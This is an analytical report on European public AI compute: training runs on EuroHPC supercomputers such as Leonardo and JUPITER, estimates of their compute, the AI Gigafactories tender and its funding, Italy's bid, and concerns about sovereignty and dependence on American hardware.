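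EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty* describes a much larger one. The Italian IT company Engineering received 300,000 node-hours on Leonardo over two months from October 2025 to train a mixture-of-experts model focused on Italian and other European languages. That is 1.2 million GPU-hours, equivalent to running about 820 GPUs continuously for the two months. At the speed Nezhurina and colleagues measured, this comes to about 8×10^23 FLOP, enough to train a model with 10 billion active parameters on 13 trillion tokens. That compute is 8% of the AI Act threshold and less than 0.2% of the estimate for Grok 4.

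The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which EUROPA won, offers more compute than any other EuroHPC award to a single AI project for which figures are available. The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing resources for one year, according to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. A company had to lead each bid, and applicants needed a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters.

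EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) counts 30,324 GPUs in operation in January 2026 and another 27,104 on the way. A 2.5% share of both is about 1,400 GPUs, or 12.6 million GPU-hours over the year. At 40% utilisation, that would provide between 1.3×10^25 and 1.8×10^25 FLOP, depending on how much of the time is on JUPITER. EUROPA could therefore pass the AI Act threshold, but with only about 3% of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

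The European Commission asked for a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters. Training a conventional model of that size on the commonly recommended 20 tokens per parameter would take about 1.9×10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the whole prize provides. A mixture-of-experts model would need much less, so EUROPA can probably meet the size requirement. However, parameter count is a weak measure of capability. The Commission associates that scale with the world's most advanced systems, but DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 400 billion parameters two years ago.

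### Models trained on public machines

Most language models trained on EuroHPC machines have fewer than 40 billion parameters. The table lists some of the main ones, with two trained on national machines for comparison. Asterisks mark compute estimated from parameter and token counts, and a dash means there is no reliable figure.

| Model and release | Machine | Parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | Training FLOP |
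|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro, 2024 | LUMI | 34 billion | 1 trillion | – | 2×10^23* |
| Viking, 2024 | LUMI | 33 billion | 2 trillion | – | 4×10^23* |
| Minerva, 2024 | Leonardo | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | – | 1×10^23* |
| Velvet, January 2025 | Leonardo | 14 billion | 4 trillion | – | 3×10^23* |
| TildeOpen, September 2025 | LUMI | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 2 million | 4×10^23* |
| Lucie, January 2025 | Jean Zay (France) | 7 billion | 2.3 trillion | 574,564 | 1×10^23* |
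| Apertus, September 2025 | Alps (Switzerland) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 million | 6.7×10^24 |

These models were all small by frontier standards when they came out, and by late 2026 they are mainly of historical interest. Apertus used about 17 times as much compute as any EuroHPC model in the table, which shows that a European public machine can support a much larger run when its operator commits thousands of GPUs to one project.

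Several of the EuroHPC models came from start-ups and university groups that would have struggled to pay for the compute. Sapienza University of Rome built Minerva, and the Italian company Almawave built Velvet. Domyn, then called iGenius, trained its 9-billion-parameter Italia model on Leonardo in 2024. The Latvian company Tilde and three other start-ups won an earlier EU competition and shared 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo. Another winner, the French firm Dragon LLM, used Leonardo and JUPITER to develop a model architecture meant to reduce energy use and running costs, according to the European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*.

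France's Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, also used Leonardo early on. It thanked Leonardo's operators and the American cloud company CoreWeave when it released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. It has since moved to private compute. Mistral trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs. In June 2025 it had announced its own data centre in France with 18,000 newer Nvidia chips.

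Those 3,000 GPUs have a combined dense peak of about 3 exaflop/s, compared with Leonardo's 5, so Mistral trained its flagship on a slower cluster than the public machine it had used two years earlier. For a company of Mistral's size, controlling a cluster seems to matter more than how fast the cluster is overall.

JUPITER has been in service only since September 2025, and the published AI work on it is still small-scale. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) reports models that analyse microscope images of human brain tissue. Pretraining them took 315,973 accelerator-hours and 9.4×10^22 FLOP, and no run used more than 256 of JUPITER's roughly 24,000 accelerators.

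OpenEuroLLM, a consortium building open models for all the EU's official languages, has announced a much larger allocation of over 10 million GPU-hours across LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). It planned to use the time mainly to test designs on smaller models in preparation for its flagship ones.

### Compute beyond pretraining

OpenEuroLLM's plan illustrates a weakness in the third premise. Developers run many experiments before they commit to a large model, and published training figures usually omit them. DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments. *Samples, Sources, Space* leaves out superseded training attempts, and testing the finished models added another 10% to the accelerator-hours.

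At the largest companies, experiments use more compute than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development, and that only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models it released. If other frontier developers have a similar split, a public machine with barely enough compute for the final run would provide much less than half of what a competitor needs.

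Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, adds to the total compute. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. The model has to generate a huge number of answers, which takes a lot of compute. xAI reported that it ran this stage for Grok 4 at the same scale as pretraining.

A commercial developer also needs compute to serve its users, and OpenAI spent the remaining $2 billion or so of its 2024 compute budget on this. EuroHPC awards are poorly suited to serving users because they last a year at most, while a commercial service has to run continuously for as long as it has customers. The IT4LIA system's inference partition and CINECA's cloud can support trials and some public services, but a company with millions of users would still need a commercial data centre. The Council regulation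 assigns "large-scale inference" to the proposed gigafactories.

### The case for other uses

Many of the people who run and use the public machines judge them by a different standard. Thomas Lippert, director of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, which hosts JUPITER, claims in Nvidia's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* that Europe leads "across the widest range of science and AI of any system worldwide". His claim is about range, and JUPITER does support an unusual mix of simulation and AI. Nvidia, which published the article, supplied JUPITER's chips.

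OpenEuroLLM makes a similar case for language models, arguing that open models let countries and companies adapt AI to their own needs while keeping control of it. Project leader Jan Hajič and technical lead Sampo Pyysalo present the EuroHPC award as a way to continue work on fully open models for European languages. Commercial developers have less reason to spend heavily on Latvian or Slovenian, and few publish their training data.

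Public machines can handle this work. Training Lucie used about 5% of one French GPU partition's annual capacity. By contrast, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy all of JUPITER for 21 months. EuroHPC had awarded time to 2,334 projects by January 2026, and giving a whole machine to one company would be hard to justify to the other users.

The defenders are right that a public supercomputer can be worth its cost without producing a frontier model. Their argument is strongest for science and for languages that commercial models handle badly, and weaker for general-purpose AI, because European firms can already download capable open models such as DeepSeek's and adapt them on a small cluster. It doesn't support Virkkunen's promise to match the best, because matching the best would require far more compute than EUROPA's prize provides.

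## The AI Gigafactories plan, Italy's bid and the objections

To get more compute than its public supercomputers provide, the EU wants companies to build AI Gigafactories. These are much larger data centres from which the EU and member states would buy computing time in advance. EuroHPC opened a tender for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026 and has since postponed the deadlines. Italy is preparing a bid for one of the largest sites. CINECA was reportedly coordinating the bid in June, but its role is now unclear.

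### What the tender requires

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) requires a gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factory. The benchmark is JUPITER, which EuroHPC counts as about 24,000 H100-equivalents. From that it derives minimums of 75,000 H100-equivalents for a medium site and 100,000 for a large one. These figures measure performance, so a site needs fewer chips if they are newer. About 40,000 GB200-generation GPUs would be enough for a large site if EuroHPC's conversion is close to the 2.5-to-1 ratio in Nvidia's specifications.

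The tender has two lots, and each site would grow in two phases:

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 4 | 3 |
| Phase 1 minimum, H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Phase 2 minimum, H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, phase 1 | Up to EUR 100 million | Up to EUR 200 million |
| EU money per site, phase 2 (not yet certain) | Up to EUR 400 million | Up to EUR 800 million |
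| Power for computing, phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026, reportedly now 30 December |

A project may spread over several places or countries, provided that one site eventually has at least 75,000 H100-equivalents.

EuroHPC wants to buy more than raw GPU time. In the first contracts, 50–60% of the public share goes to platforms on which researchers and developers train and adapt models. The rest goes to ready-made AI services, mainly for public administrations and small firms. For exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training a large foundation model, the operator must provide an undivided block of the machine on a "best-efforts basis", so public users aren't guaranteed a very large training run.

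### How the money works

The winning consortium raises the capital, builds the data centre, buys the chips and pays the running costs. It has up to 18 months from signing the contract to open the site. EuroHPC and the participating countries then pay for computing time in instalments over five years, at a price agreed in advance. The consortium can show that contract to banks and investors as guaranteed income, which is why EuroHPC describes the public bodies as an "anchor customer".

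The EU's payments to each site can't exceed the ceilings in the table or 17% of the site's spending on computing infrastructure, whichever is lower. Buildings, general utilities and running costs don't count towards that spending. One or more participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution.

EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory costs at least EUR 4–5 billion. Suppose a large site costs EUR 5 billion and the consortium spends 70% of that on computing infrastructure (the 70% is an assumption):

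- Computing infrastructure: 70% of EUR 5 billion = EUR 3.5 billion
- Maximum EU contribution: 17% of EUR 3.5 billion = EUR 595 million
- Matching national contribution: EUR 595 million
- Total public purchases: EUR 1.19 billion, or 24% of the cost of the site

The consortium would have to recover the other EUR 3.8 billion, and most of its running costs, from other customers.

Most of the public money is also uncertain. The EU's current budget, which ends in 2027, provides EUR 1 billion for all seven sites. Another EUR 4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which EU institutions are still negotiating. In the example, the EU and the matching countries would firmly commit at most EUR 400 million, 8% of the cost. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the roughly EUR 1 billion committed with the EUR 30 billion in the Commission's publicity.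 The larger figure assumes up to EUR 5 billion from the EU, the same from member states, and more than EUR 20 billion from private investors.

The 17% limit makes even the committed EU funding hard to collect in full. A large site must spend about EUR 1.18 billion on computing infrastructure to receive EUR 200 million in phase 1. The required 40,000 H100-equivalents would cost about EUR 580 million at the IT4LIA system's estimated price of about EUR 14,500 each, and the EU would pay only about EUR 100 million of that. To receive the full amount, a consortium would have to build about twice the minimum or choose more expensive equipment.

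### The moving deadlines

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gave the original deadline for bids as 12 November 2026. By early October, Italian news reports gave the deadline as 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the postponement followed a lack of bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for large contracts often file close to the deadline.

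On 5 November EuroHPC postponed the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The Lot 2 deadline stayed at 3 December. For technical reasons, EuroHPC also discarded every draft and submitted tender in its system, so any early bidder had to file again.

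*Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), a Europa Press article carried by El Derecho, then reported that Lot 2 had moved to 30 December to give bidders more time. The article relied on unnamed sources, so this date is less certain than the others.

The Commission still plans to choose the winning consortia in early 2027. If they sign contracts that spring, they have until about autumn 2028 to open their first phase. Funding for the second phase can't arrive before 2028, and they then have up to 12 months to expand. Full-size gigafactories are therefore unlikely before 2029.

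### Italy's bid and CINECA's part in it

In June 2026 the news agency Adnkronos reported that CINECA and AI4I, the Turin institute that also helps fund IT4LIA, were coordinating the team behind the Italian project. The article, carried by OlbiaNotizie as *AI, Urso*, named Eni and the defence company Leonardo S.p.A. as the planned main partners. Adolfo Urso, the industry minister, did not confirm this account and said only that work was progressing quickly.

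The prime minister's office took a larger role over the summer, inviting the heads of Italy's big state-controlled companies to a meeting in July. On 2 August Urso announced that Italy was a candidate, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, though this did not mean that Italy had filed a tender.

A second meeting followed around the end of September. Mannelli (2026), in *IA, alleanza italiana da 1,2 miliardi per la Gigafactory Ue*, relays a report by the newspaper Corriere della Sera that lists the participants:

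- the energy companies Eni and Enel
- Leonardo S.p.A.
- the engineering company Saipem
- Snam and Terna, which run the national gas and electricity grids
- the broadband network company Fibercop
- CDP, the state-controlled investment bank

The Treasury was to set up a new company for the consortium. The first phase was planned at EUR 1.2 billion, followed by EUR 2.2 billion, and the total could exceed EUR 5 billion.

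CINECA is not on that list, but that does not mean it has left the project. The meetings brought together companies that could supply capital, energy and networks, while CINECA's strength is running large computers. Under the tender, each bid needs a coordinator under EU control, which can be an organisation that already hosts a EuroHPC machine on behalf of a member state. CINECA could therefore coordinate the bid, operate the site or advise the consortium. If it has no part, Italy's gigafactory would have a different operator from its public supercomputers, and IT4LIA's users would have no obvious way to move from the supercomputers to the gigafactory.

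Italy is probably bidding in Lot 2. Zapponini (2026), in *Ecco perché la Gigafactory italiana per l'AI*, reports that Italy wants a "large" gigafactory and names Germany and a joint Spanish–Portuguese project as competitors. The planned first phase of EUR 1.2 billion also fits Lot 2, because a consortium must spend almost exactly that much on computing infrastructure to receive the full EUR 200 million from the EU. Italy, alone or with other participating countries, would have to contribute at least as much as the EU.

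Three large sites are available, so Italy could win one even if Germany and Spain do too. But Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) also lists Greece among Spain's rivals. Spain seems to have a more settled team, with the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing.

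Italian reports mention Genoa more than any other site. Alessio Butti, the government undersecretary responsible for digital innovation, praised the city's AI sector and judged it fit to be "part of the team", according to Adnkronos' *Butti* (2026). That wording leaves open whether Genoa would host the main site or a smaller one. Italy does not appear to have filed a bid by early December, but it has until 30 December if that deadline is correct.

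### American customers and investors

In a September 2025 speech, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented the gigafactories as essential to Europe's "future independence". Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the speech and disputes how much independence the plan will deliver.

The tender's treatment of hyperscalers supports this criticism. The operator must keep a site's core data in the EU, under EU jurisdiction and protected from foreign legal demands. But companies that buy large blocks of capacity, including American hyperscalers, may run their own services on it, and these services "may not be subject to" the sovereignty conditions. A European firm that bought computing time from an American company inside a gigafactory could therefore be as exposed to the US CLOUD Act as it would be in that company's own data centre.

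EuroHPC JU justifies the exemption by arguing that large cloud companies can help a new site open on time and cover its costs. It requires operators to screen end users across the whole site, including those who come through a hyperscaler. A public governance body must also approve any access agreement with a foreign organisation that could threaten the EU's security or interests.

These checks control who uses the chips, which helps keep out hostile users but does little about the CLOUD Act. The tender's sovereignty section also does not cap the share of a site that exempt customers can occupy. It asks consortia to widen their customer base over time, but a site could satisfy the tender while selling most of its early capacity to American companies.

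Foreign investors raise a separate problem. EuroHPC admits companies from all OECD countries, including the United States, because it doubts that the EU market can supply everything a gigafactory needs. Its main safeguard is that the coordinator must be under EU control and lead the project in practice. But if a consortium forms a joint company, one of its shareholders can be the coordinator instead of the company itself. The rules don't clearly prevent non-European investors from holding most of the shares alongside a European coordinator. The public governance body would have to approve later changes of ownership, so the best time to prevent this is the initial selection.

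### Whether there is enough demand

In the worked example, about three quarters of the investment depends on customers other than the EU and the contributing states. Von der Leyen called the private sector's initial response "overwhelming", but early expressions of interest required little from companies, so binding bids will be a better test of their commitment.

The queues for EuroHPC's existing machines show that European researchers and start-ups want more compute, but not how much they would pay for it, because EuroHPC gives them time on the machines for free. Mistral, one of the few European developers that could fill a large part of a gigafactory, has announced its own data centre.

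The EU replies that its guaranteed purchases reduce the risk enough for private investors to provide the rest. This is plausible for a consortium that already has a large commercial customer. For a consortium without one, the guaranteed purchases cover only a small part of the cost, and hyperscalers are the obvious candidates to fill the gap, so weak European demand would make the sovereignty problem worse.

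### American chips

The gigafactories will run mainly on American accelerators, at least at first. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia get hardware, and it presents these as part of the EU's trade deal with the United States, according to El Derecho. The letters may reduce the risk of shortages, but they make supply depend on relations with Washington.

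EuroHPC's scoring favours bids with the latest chips. Economía Digital reported on 19 November that Brussels was demanding more powerful chips, which pushed consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive products.

EuroHPC's answer is a gradual transition to European technology. It encourages bidders to introduce European chips by the second phase if these are mature and competitive. It is stricter about software and expects a European-controlled system to run the site within the fourth year of operation. Public payments last five years from the opening, so a consortium could depend on foreign software for most of the contract. Open-source tools make the software goal realistic, but no European company yet sells an accelerator that could replace Nvidia's for training large models.

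### Size and timing

Even at full size, the gigafactories would be small beside the leading American sites. If all seven met only their minimums, together they would have 220,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase, about as many as xAI's Colossus had in early 2025, and 600,000 in the second, compared with about one million planned for Abilene alone when fully built.

The first phase would add little to what some countries already have. Leonardo, LISA and the IT4LIA system together have slightly more capacity than a medium gigafactory would need to open. A large one would start with about one and a half times the capacity of the Bologna site.

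The delays widen the gap. If the performance of leading clusters keeps doubling every nine months, the largest will have more than five million H100-equivalents by autumn 2028. A large gigafactory that opened then with the minimum 40,000 would be less than 1% of that size.

EuroHPC sets no upper limit on a site's size, so a consortium with enough private money can build far beyond the minimum, though EU funding is capped. The plan would also be a real improvement for European developers. At 40% utilisation, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in about five months, compared with 21 months for JUPITER. But one developer would need the whole site, and Grok 4 would be more than three years old when the site was complete. The gigafactories could support strong European models, but at the minimum sizes they would not let Europe compete in the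 largest training runs.

### A "CERN for AI"

Francesco Boccia, a senator from Italy's opposition Democratic Party, supports the government's bid but argues that a gigafactory "alone is not enough", as Zapponini reports. He thinks the state should have its own technological capacity and not merely be a customer. He calls for a publicly controlled national AI centre and a European CERN for AI, a reference to the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly. He also wants the polytechnics of Milan, Turin and Bari to join the Italian consortium.

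Boccia presents these as additions to the gigafactory, but a publicly run laboratory could also replace it. The laboratory would not need hyperscalers to fill its machines, and its governing states could reserve most of its capacity for a few large projects. Its ownership would resemble CINECA's arrangement with EuroHPC, on a much larger scale. Open Future notes that the 2026 regulation allowed public bodies to contribute directly to the investment as well as buy computing time.

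The cost is less prohibitive than EuroHPC's estimate suggests. EuroHPC puts each site at EUR 4–5 billion, so the EUR 2 billion that the EU and member states would firmly commit to the seven gigafactories would pay for at most half of one. At the IT4LIA system's estimated price, the same EUR 2 billion would buy about 140,000 H100-equivalents, more than the minimum for a large gigafactory. That excludes the building, the power supply and most running costs. A public laboratory would have to cover those running costs every year without commercial income.

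Governance may be harder than funding. Member states would have to agree on one location after competing for seven, and then let a few teams use most of a machine that they all paid for.
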